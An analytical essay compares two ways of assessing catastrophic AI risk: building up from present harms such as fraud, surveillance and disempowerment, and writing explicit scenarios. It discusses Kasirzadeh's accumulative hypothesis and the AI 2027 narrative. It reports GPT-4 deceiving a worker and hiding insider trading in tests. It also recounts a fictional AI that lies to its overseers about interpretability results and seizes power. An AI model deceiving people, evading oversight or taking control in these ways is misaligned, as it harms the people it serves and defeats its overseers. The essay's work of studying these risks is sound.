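# Assessing Catastrophic AI Risk: Accumulating Present Harms or Explicit Scenarios

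## The two approaches and the question that divides them

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes, or helps to cause, harm on the scale of millions of deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Nobody has observed such an event, so researchers cannot estimate its likelihood from past cases. Some start from the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud, manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, and ask whether it could add up to a catastrophe. Others write out sequences of events that end in catastrophe and ask how likely each one is. The two camps have argued in public since 2023, often without separating the question of how a catastrophe would come about from the question of how anyone could find out beforehand.

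### Harm, risk and catastrophe

Harm is damage that someone suffers. It may be physical, emotional, financial or environmental, or a loss of control over one's own life. Risk concerns harm that may or may not happen, and people use the word in several senses without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five, four of which are very common in writing about AI.

Suppose a clinic lets a chatbot answer patients' questions about their medicines. A nurse who calls a wrong dose "a risk of the chatbot" means an unwanted event. A colleague who says that the real risk is poor testing means the cause of that event. An auditor who puts the risk at 1% means its probability. The clinic's insurer means the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, works out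 nearly this case, with a 1% chance of incorrect medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000:

0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation

(The sum assumes that every wrong answer ends in a claim, which is surely too pessimistic, but it shows the form of the calculation.)

Expected loss became a standard meaning of "risk" only after a study of nuclear reactor safety used it in 1975. It works best where failures are common enough to count. The clinic can count the chatbot's errors by checking a few thousand answers, but there is no similar record for the collapse of a civilisation, so any probability rests largely on judgement. Different meanings of "risk" may contribute to some disagreements about AI. A person who calls bias a bigger risk than extinction may be thinking of what causes harm today, while the listener hears a claim about expected loss.

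Sources set different thresholds for calling a harm "catastrophic". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the definition closest to the one above, as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and treats global democratic collapse as equivalent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets it at a harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. The 2023 version of the AI company Anthropic's safety policy set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but also required that an AI model have "directly caused" them.

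Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects to both parts of Anthropic's definition. The company gave no rigorous justification for its numbers, and a developer could argue for a higher threshold simply to escape stricter rules. The phrase "directly caused" is a more serious problem because it excludes a disaster to which many models each contributed a little, or one in which AI set off an arms race that ended in war. Adopting this definition therefore rules out slow catastrophes with many causes before anyone examines the evidence.

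Existential risk, the most severe kind of catastrophic risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts a permanent dystopia as existential. Humanity can recover from other catastrophes, as Europe did after the Black Death killed about a third of its people. The distinction matters for the burden of proof because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it takes less to show that AI could badly disrupt society than to show that it could cause human extinction.

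### What counts as evidence

The cumulative-harms approach draws its evidence from present harms, using incident reports, audits, court cases, and measurements of systems in use. This evidence is plentiful. By 2025, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, held more than 1,000 entries. Researchers use such evidence to describe who gets hurt, by what mechanism, and how one harm contributes to another. For example, they might combine reports of voice-cloning fraud with surveys of whether people still trust phone calls from their bank or government. The most valuable result would be a warning that an institution is losing its resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb a shock and recover, but this work does not produce a probability of catastrophe on its own.

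The scenario approach draws on tests of what AI systems can do, arguments about what more capable ones would do, historical analogies and expert judgement. It produces a chain of steps, any of which a critic can doubt. Chin's chains have three main parts: a hazard (a model able to carry out cyberattacks), the event it leads to (someone uses the model for an attack) and the consequence (critical infrastructure fails). Chin assigns no probabilities, though other scenario writers do. Some scenarios are as long as a novella, such as *AI 2027*, a narrative published in 2025 that follows a fictional AI company towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

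*Dark Speculation* (2025) gives a technical reason to speculate about catastrophes even though there is so much real harm to study. Transport failures, power grid failures, engineered pathogens and military escalation would each come about differently and have their own distribution of losses. Nobody knows the average of any of these distributions, or how heavy its tail is (how much probability lies on the very worst outcomes). Someone has to describe such events before anyone can begin to quantify them.

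### Pathway and method

How to assess catastrophic AI risk and how quickly a catastrophe would unfold are separate questions. Participants in the debate understandably link them, tending to assume that present harms go with slow decline and scenarios with sudden takeover.

One distinction concerns the pathway to catastrophe. On an accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes collapse. On a decisive pathway, one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. The other distinction is whether people assess the danger from present harms or from scenarios. The two distinctions together give four combinations.

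| | Assessed from present harms | Assessed by scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Accumulative pathway** | The stock market "Flash Crash" of 2010, after years in which algorithms took over trading | Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, in which a weakened world collapses after a cyberattack |
| **Decisive pathway** | Deception by the model GPT-4 in tests, as an early sign of what a takeover would require | Chin's map of a superintelligent system that makes bioweapons and drones and causes extinction |

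The arguments in the upper right cell depart most from the usual pairing, because they describe a slow collapse but rely entirely on scenarios. Kasirzadeh is the leading defender of the accumulative pathway, and her main illustration is a thought experiment. She imagines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and unemployment weakening the world of 2040 until an attack blacks out power grids on three continents. Chin maps a scenario in which capable AI systems displace workers, people can no longer afford basic needs, and humans gradually lose their autonomy.

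A sudden catastrophe can be preceded by precursors, which are smaller incidents that share part of its causal chain. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that an AI system without robots could still act on the world by deceiving and manipulating people. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had already shown some ability to do this. In one test it got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep machines out, and in a simulated trading job it used inside information and concealed that it had done so. Häggström calls these cases isolated and relatively harmless. They are evidence about one step in the causal chain, and a scenario is still needed for the remaining steps.

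Chin also looks for historical precedents, with mixed results. The example for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the army overthrew President Allende six months after his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%. The coup is evidence that a hidden conspiracy can succeed quickly and with little visible warning, but all the conspirators were human. For gradual loss of control, Chin uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values. The crash took minutes but followed a years-long shift to automated trading, which fits the accumulative pattern well. However, prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is also evidence of resilience.

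Even in the lower right cell, where one would expect the most thorough scenarios, the work is less detailed than its reputation suggests. Chin observes that arguments for sudden loss of control typically leave out the concrete physical steps. Their proponents reason from general premises about superintelligence to disaster as the default outcome.

Keeping the two distinctions separate affects which conclusions the evidence can support. A flaw in a takeover scenario does not weaken the case that harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. Extensive evidence of present harms also does not establish that any catastrophe would happen slowly.

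### Two research communities

The habit of conflating pathway and method has a social history. AI ethics deals mainly with bias, privacy, misinformation and other harms of existing systems, while AI safety deals mainly with keeping very capable systems under human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence as a threat to human existence. In 2016 a research agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into engineering tasks. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, shaped the field's priorities. Ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified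 objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for an old injustice that the system has copied and amplified.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that until a few months earlier he had thought the two names were near-synonyms, and that he had since learned the communities "despise each other". Publication records suggest a milder divide. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Yet 51% of authors with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields, so the communities are separated more by co-authorship than by subject.

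Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers engaged with the other field. The model classified 95.4% of them as "disengagement". Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since a paper on noisy sensor data has little reason to discuss hiring bias. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, making up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

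The boundary between the two approaches is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety should not be defined by catastrophe alone and that no sharp line separates catastrophic harms from others. In 2024 Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, proposed dropping the popular labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many leading experts by then thought the decisive breakthrough might come within the decade.

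### The statement of May 2023

Open hostility is rare in research papers but has been easier to find in open letters and the press. In March 2023 a widely publicised letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from the actions of people and companies.

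Then, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories wanted "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told The New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks and remedies. The signatories therefore endorsed a view about an outcome without committing themselves to a particular pathway or method.

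In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply published the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took the phrase "risk from AI" to imply an autonomous rogue agent, a pathway the signatories had not specified. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories believed instead that the danger awaited some unpredictable scientific advance, the harms already under way should come first. This dilemma leaves out a middle position, in which the danger is some years off and preparing for it also takes years.

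The reading was too narrow in any case. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reports that the Center's website listed four disaster scenarios. Only the one about weapons resembles a sudden catastrophe. The others were misinformation that destabilises society, power concentrated in fewer and fewer hands, and humanity weakened by its dependence on machines.

A few weeks later, members of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, published a statement urging policymakers to use the tools already developed by research on existing harms. More than 250 people eventually signed it. *Nature* ran an editorial against doomsday talk. Yet the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had already called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. According to NPR (2023),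 Hendrycks also wrote on Twitter that managing several risks at once was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". Kasirzadeh signed both statements.

These exchanges involved three claims, which people on both sides often made together. Arvind Narayanan, for example, told the BBC that the AI of the day was "nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise" and that, as a result, talk of them had drawn attention away from near-term harms. The first part of his remark concerns credibility, or whether a method of assessment gives good reason to believe its conclusions about catastrophe. The second part concerns attention, and states what has become known as the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention or resources away from present harms. The dilemma that Narayanan and his co-authors posed concerns priority, or which risks most deserve money, talent and effort.

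Settling one of the three does not settle the others. A scenario may be credible and still be a lower priority than work that is cheaper or more urgent. Talk of extinction could conceivably draw a larger audience to AI ethics even if every extinction scenario were wrong.

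## How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

The cumulative-harms approach is credible only if some mechanism makes the harms of AI compound. Large harms do not always compound. Road traffic, for example, kills more than a million people a year, and no society has collapsed because of it. Kasirzadeh has proposed the most detailed mechanism for AI, and several later writers have built on her argument or criticized it.

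### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, which researchers have also applied to financial shocks and climate tipping points. She treats the world as a set of linked subsystems, chiefly the economy, politics and the military. Her argument has six premises:

1. Many AI systems cause disruptions that are serious locally but nowhere near catastrophic.
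2. These disruptions spread to connected systems. One trading error can set off a chain of automated responses, and one failed power station can bring down others on the same grid.
3. Disruptions from different sources amplify each other. One AI system's error becomes another's input, and some effects loop back and enlarge their own cause.
4. Society loses resilience, so it corrects itself less well after each new disruption.
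5. A trigger arrives, which by this stage can be quite modest.
6. Failures cascade through the subsystems and civilisation collapses without recovering.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI causes local disruptions, and engineers have studied cascades in real power grids. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which covers AI's environmental risks, describes how an initial failure could spread quickly through a food system that relies on AI for irrigation, pest control or logistics. The premises about lost resilience and failed recovery are much harder to support.

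Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases and of nuclear arsenals. Both comparisons depend on what is added lasting, a condition she leaves implicit. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and warheads remain until someone dismantles them. AI harms likewise accumulate only where the damage lasts. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to steal a customer's money, the bank may refund it within weeks. But if millions of people stop trusting phone calls, that distrust could still be there years later when a government needs to reach them in an emergency.

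### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh calls her story of 2040 "the perfect storm MISTER", after the harms it combines: Manipulation, Insecurity threats, Surveillance and erosion of Trust, Economic destabilisation, and Rights infringement. In the story, AI assistants help to run cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart devices, at first to steal identities and later to build botnets (networks of hijacked machines) that can attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the surveillance practices of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while companies have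 resisted the taxes that would fund a universal basic income. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology and financial system.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that attempts to restore order fail. AI errors that used to be minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Each government is busy with its own crisis, so nobody coordinates a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that such a collapse could be irreversible.

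The story is most useful for linking harms that people usually study separately. In it, for instance, propaganda matters because of a blackout. But the trigger is a strange choice for an argument about modest triggers, because a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster in any year. The story also doesn't show how a healthier world would have coped with the attack. Some of the harms have little visible effect on the outcome. The engineered pathogens never reappear, and the collapse would happen in much the same way without the rights infringements.

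Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative pathway with the decisive one in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it grows. In a takeover, the trouble starts with a single misaligned superintelligence. It is connected to almost everything, so its effects reach every subsystem quickly. Its power only grows, because each computer it acquires helps it acquire the next, and nothing limits it the way scarce prey limits predators. On the accumulative pathway, the trouble starts in many unremarkable AI systems, each of which affects only a cluster of institutions. Society can correct itself at first, but this ability later wears out.

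Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative pathway is a zigzag because she allows for partial recoveries along the way. Her conclusion that small harms could add up to a catastrophe follows only if those recoveries keep falling short.

### An illustration with numbers

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that one shock strikes society each year. Its severity follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so small shocks are common and large ones increasingly rare. Society has a buffer, a single number that stands for its resilience, and it collapses if a shock exceeds the buffer. The chance of collapse in any one year is then:

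P(collapse) = e^(−buffer/10)

With a buffer of 100, the annual chance of collapse is about 0.005%, or about once in 22,000 years. With a buffer of 50, it is about 0.7%, or about once in 150 years. Halving the buffer makes collapse roughly 150 times as likely, even though the shocks are no worse. The accumulative hypothesis is attractive mainly because it requires no superintelligence or unprecedented event, only a society that has become less able to withstand shocks.

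(The factor of 150 owes a great deal to the exponential distribution. Under a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls with the square of that size, halving the buffer would only quadruple the danger. Erosion would matter less in such a world, and rare giant shocks would matter more.)

If harms remove 3 points from the buffer every year and society restores all 3, the buffer stays at 100 and the chance of a collapse within fifty years is about 0.2%. If society restores only 2, the buffer falls to 50 over the same period and the chance is about 7%. The flow of harm is the same in both cases, so you couldn't distinguish them by counting harms.

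Repair may also speed up or slow down as the damage grows. The table adds a case of each kind.

| Repair each year | Buffer after 50 years | Chance of collapse in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 | 0.005% |
| 2 points | 50 | 0.7% |
| A tenth of whatever is missing | 70 | 0.09% |
| 3% of the remaining buffer, after a one-off loss of 10 points | 56 | 0.4% |

If a society repairs a tenth of its missing buffer each year, it repairs more as the damage grows, and the buffer settles at 70. If its repairs instead depend on the strength it has left, harm and repair can balance at 100, but a single 10-point setback starts a decline that brings the buffer to zero in about 78 years.

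### Whether society repairs itself

This kind of slide has happened on a smaller scale. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe a city that gradually falls under the control of organised crime. The gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which weakens the institutions that could have stopped it and makes each success easier than the last. They suspect that most existential risks would look something like this, including a takeover by misaligned AI, though they admit they have no tight argument for it. If they are right, the accumulative and decisive pathways differ less than Kasirzadeh suggests, because even a takeover would usually begin with a period in which humanity gradually loses its capacity to respond.

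Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. People in her scenario offer no meaningful opposition as they slide towards disaster, but he argues that real people organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters recently went on strike over the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, which counts against a uniform global decline. The European Union's tradition of social protection, for example, might absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere.

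The complaint is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh does include resistance. Citizens object to surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. Her 2040 scenario includes protests and riots, but no resistance that succeeds. Jedlička's historical cases do not fill that gap very well, since he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects some conflicts over AI to turn violent, and warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may simply have been lucky. Protest might therefore rebuild the buffer or become the next shock, and his paper does not specify the conditions for either outcome.

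Repair could also be deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures that build resilience, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, plans for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and media literacy programmes. It finds current efforts uneven and largely untested. The rate of repair, which the toy example depends on, is therefore close to unknown.

### Present AI as a risk factor

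Another argument is that AI makes other catastrophes more likely, even if its harms would not bring down civilisation by themselves. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made this argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), a few months before the release of ChatGPT. An existential risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity could survive the war itself, but the fighting might push someone to use nuclear or biological weapons.

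Their paper describes how existing AI could contribute to dangers that researchers had already identified. Containing a pandemic requires the public to trust health advice enough to wear masks and accept vaccines, and much of the misinformation about COVID-19 circulated on social media, where AI systems select what people see. Misinformation can undermine climate policy in the same way. An AI arms race between states could also tempt developers to cut corners on safety, draw money and attention away from other dangers, and make nuclear war more likely. In the toy example, misinformation lowers the buffer and an arms race makes the shocks bigger.

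Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest studying AI's effect on relations between states first, because their map links it to five of their six sources of existential risk. The map links surveillance to only one, the rise of a stable repressive regime. They call any ranking based on the map "speculative at best", because its arrows have no magnitudes.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's claim is easier to defend than Kasirzadeh's because it does not require a general loss of resilience. Distrust of vaccines alone could turn a containable outbreak into a catastrophe, and researchers can study that link without a theory of how civilisations fall. But calling AI a "risk factor" means little until someone estimates the size of the effect, because almost anything that makes politics worse, including a recession, slightly raises the chance of some existential catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify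 ways AI raises existential risk but set aside its benefits, as they acknowledge, so they leave open whether it raises the risk on balance. If AI speeds up vaccine development, for example, it might reduce the danger from pandemics by more than misinformation increases it.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*The AI Risk Spectrum* applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to what it calls systemic risks. It lists five accumulative kinds: the erosion of shared knowledge, the concentration of power, mass unemployment, value lock-in (one set of values becoming permanent) and enfeeblement (people losing skills and agency as they grow dependent on machines). Most of these could develop fully without a sudden crisis such as a blackout or a riot.

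In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain how a process of this kind could be an existential catastrophe. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's help. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, institutions need people less. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. AI would also give the state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise to defend themselves. Nobody has to seize power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and that it could plausibly lead to extinction because people need substantial resources to flourish and might be unable to secure them without influence.

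This pathway has neither a trigger nor a collapse. Society might even become more resilient, since one that AI runs efficiently could withstand shocks that would have wrecked an earlier one. But people would matter less in it every year, and anyone who monitored only resilience would miss that decline.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes the economic step. It argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital and receive the income from AI. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, states could tax it. People with money would also still decide which books and films succeed, even if AI made all of them. The notes accept that wealth and power could end up in very few hands. But they argue that it is hard to believe the leaders of the main AI powers and companies, a few dozen people with truthful superintelligent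 advisers, would all lose control as well, unless the AI were misaligned (pursuing aims that its owners did not intend). The notes estimate that such a loss of control without misalignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

A world in which a few dozen people permanently rule everyone else might well be the kind of dystopia that some definitions of existential risk include. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, rejects the idea that aligned AI would solve the problem. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that ordinary competition would create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its user. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose out to one that does not, even if both companies' AI systems are loyal. AI that is aligned in the sense of doing what each user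 wants can still help users compete their way into an outcome that none of them would choose. AI aligned with the interests of humanity as a whole would presumably prevent this, but that is a far more demanding standard.

The LessWrong notes also argue that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. They can do this only if they notice the problem. Chin points out that the hazard at the start of this pathway, AI with general capabilities, may well look like a benefit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decrease too subtly for people to detect before they have ceded their authority. It also calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

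Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for signs of what it calls situational disempowerment. Deferring to the assistant does not count by itself, but it does if, for example, it distorts the user's view of reality. The paper distinguishes situational disempowerment from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The difference limits what the data can show, because a person who relies too heavily on a chatbot can stop using it, whereas people excluded from society's central institutions have fewer ways to change anything.

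Here too, the weak point is the claim that the harm would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that delegating decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the systems, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that all of these conditions disappear. According to Jedlička, they say little about revolt because they assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold it off. That assumption may be right, but it is a prediction about military and police technology and needs its own evidence.

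### Objections to the hypothesis

Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered each time. Kasirzadeh replies that none of them was as interconnected as today's world, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains why a modern collapse might be fast and global, but not why it would be permanent, and COVID-19 is an awkward example because most economies were growing again within two years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that human populations are widely dispersed, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Recovery would not require them to rebuild today's institutions.

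The objection therefore seriously undermines the claim about existential risk. It does much less to undermine the claim about catastrophic risk, which Kasirzadeh mentions as a weaker reading of her hypothesis, because millions of people could die in a collapse from which humanity later recovered. The fallen civilisations of the past support this weaker reading, since they show that complex societies can collapse.

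Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that so many interacting disruptions are impossible to track. She calls the complexity an advantage, because a model that includes it is more realistic than a story about a single rogue machine and can guide the search for early warning signs. But a realistic model may still be useless for prediction. She acknowledges that the monitoring systems need significant development and recommends computer simulations to test the hypothesis, although her paper contains none. Work on measuring resilience is also at an early stage. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), for instance, takes an existing framework for assessing societal capacity and extends it to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such a framework could eventually provide a measurement to replace the invented number in the toy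 example.

Kasirzadeh also writes of disruptions crossing "critical thresholds" without specifying any. In a footnote she lists what could help to set one, such as historical precedents and expert consensus, but leaves the task for other work. Without a specified threshold, no period of calm would count against the hypothesis, because its defenders could always say the threshold had not yet been reached. The formula in the toy example has no threshold. The chance of collapse rises as the buffer shrinks, and Kasirzadeh could restate her claim in the same form. She would then need to measure resilience over time and show that it was falling, which is difficult but possible in principle.

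The hypothesis can also be applied too broadly. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI, which it describes as likely to set off "cascading dynamics leading to catastrophic transitions". Its historical parallel is the industrial revolution, which brought misery and unrest. But the industrialising societies survived and grew richer, so the parallel is better evidence that such harms can cascade than that they lead to catastrophe.

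Many present harms have no evident route to catastrophe. A hiring tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group does them real injustice, but it is hard to see how their rejections would bring down a power grid or start a war. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, and says she chose the ingredients of MISTER for their potential to affect whole systems. Discrimination enters her story only through profiling and surveillance. Including the hiring tool would require showing that its damage lasts and that it reaches an institution many other people depend on. That might be possible if most large employers bought the same tool and shut the same group out of work for years, and if the resulting anger made a country harder to govern in a crisis. Each of those steps would need evidence, and a record of biased decisions would be only the first piece.

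## How catastrophe scenarios are built

Explaining how biased hiring could leave a country unable to cope with a crisis already means writing a scenario. People use the word "scenario" for at least four kinds of work, which support very different conclusions.

### Four kinds of scenario

The best-known thought experiment about AI is the paperclip maximizer, which Nick Bostrom described in 2003. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The story is a counterexample to the idea that a machine would have to hate people to kill them. It is not a forecast, and it gives no information about how likely such an outcome is. It also assumes that a very intelligent system could keep such a pointless goal, which needs a separate argument.

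A dated narrative, such as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), places particular events in particular months. Such a story can show that a course of events is internally consistent, and readers can later check how much of it came true. Some of it will almost certainly be wrong, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

A causal pathway model sets out only the steps from a source of risk to a harm, without characters or dates, and sometimes gives each step a probability. It is mainly useful for finding the step most worth blocking, provided that the modeller has included the right steps.

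Planners also write sets of contrasting futures, without claiming that any one of them will happen, and check whether a plan would work in all of them. This exercise doesn't help them decide which future to expect. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a future in which AI capabilities plateau. Developers run out of high-quality data, more computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, and AI agents keep losing track of long tasks. The progress of 2026 makes that future look unlikely, but it could still show a government the downsides of its safety rules if the danger never materialized.

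### The making of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the most prominent dated narrative about AI catastrophe and has the longest public record of checks. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors started from the present day, asked what would happen next, and continued period by period until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games about how events might unfold) and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

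Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not trying to reach any particular ending. That is true of the ending they wrote first, in which everyone dies. They added a hopeful ending later, and the AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that it was harder to write because this time they were aiming for a good outcome. The two endings therefore do not deserve equal weight as predictions.

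On the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each one is unlikely.

The title of AI 2027 has misled many readers about how confident its authors were that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but the dates by which they each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2035. They originally explained this in a footnote and moved the explanation to the foreword in November 2025.

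### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain focuses on AI that helps with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without that help. China begins to merge its AI projects in mid-2026. In February 2027, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2.

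By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this would only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become bottlenecks. Overall AI progress would roughly double, since about half of past progress came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. But each generation of AI helps to build the next, and the multiplier for algorithmic progress rises from 4 to 2,000 by the time superintelligence arrives, around the end of 2027.

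Along the way, OpenBrain's AI develops long-term goals that nobody intended and plans to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. Researchers discover that it has been lying about the results of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), probably because that research could expose it. After the news leaks, a few company leaders and defence officials must decide whether to go back to a less capable model while China is only months behind.

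In the race ending, they carry on. The government deploys the AI throughout the military and among policymakers, and the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to extend its role. It directs a rapid build-up of robots and, once there are enough, releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. This is a decisive pathway, but the takeover succeeds only because officials have already handed over so much power voluntarily.

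In the slowdown ending, outside researchers help build AI systems whose reasoning people can read and check. Those systems lead to a superintelligence that obeys a committee of OpenBrain leaders and government officials. The AI Futures Project writes that the committee governs mostly to humanity's benefit and gives the public access to the AI, but warns on the same page that such a group could seize total control. This ending avoids extinction, but it depends on the good behaviour of a few people who would be hard to remove.

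### The timeline model and its revisions

Research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security support the story. The timeline model has turned out to be the weakest. It relied on the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The forecasters extrapolated this to the point where AI could replace programmers.

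Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what time horizon would be long enough to replace a programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last.

An invented example shows how much depends on that. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all future doublings is then:

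6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

If each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle takes 10% less time than the last, AI could handle tasks of any length within five years, whether its limit today is a minute or a month. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, and a few years of data are hardly enough to establish whether doublings will keep speeding up.

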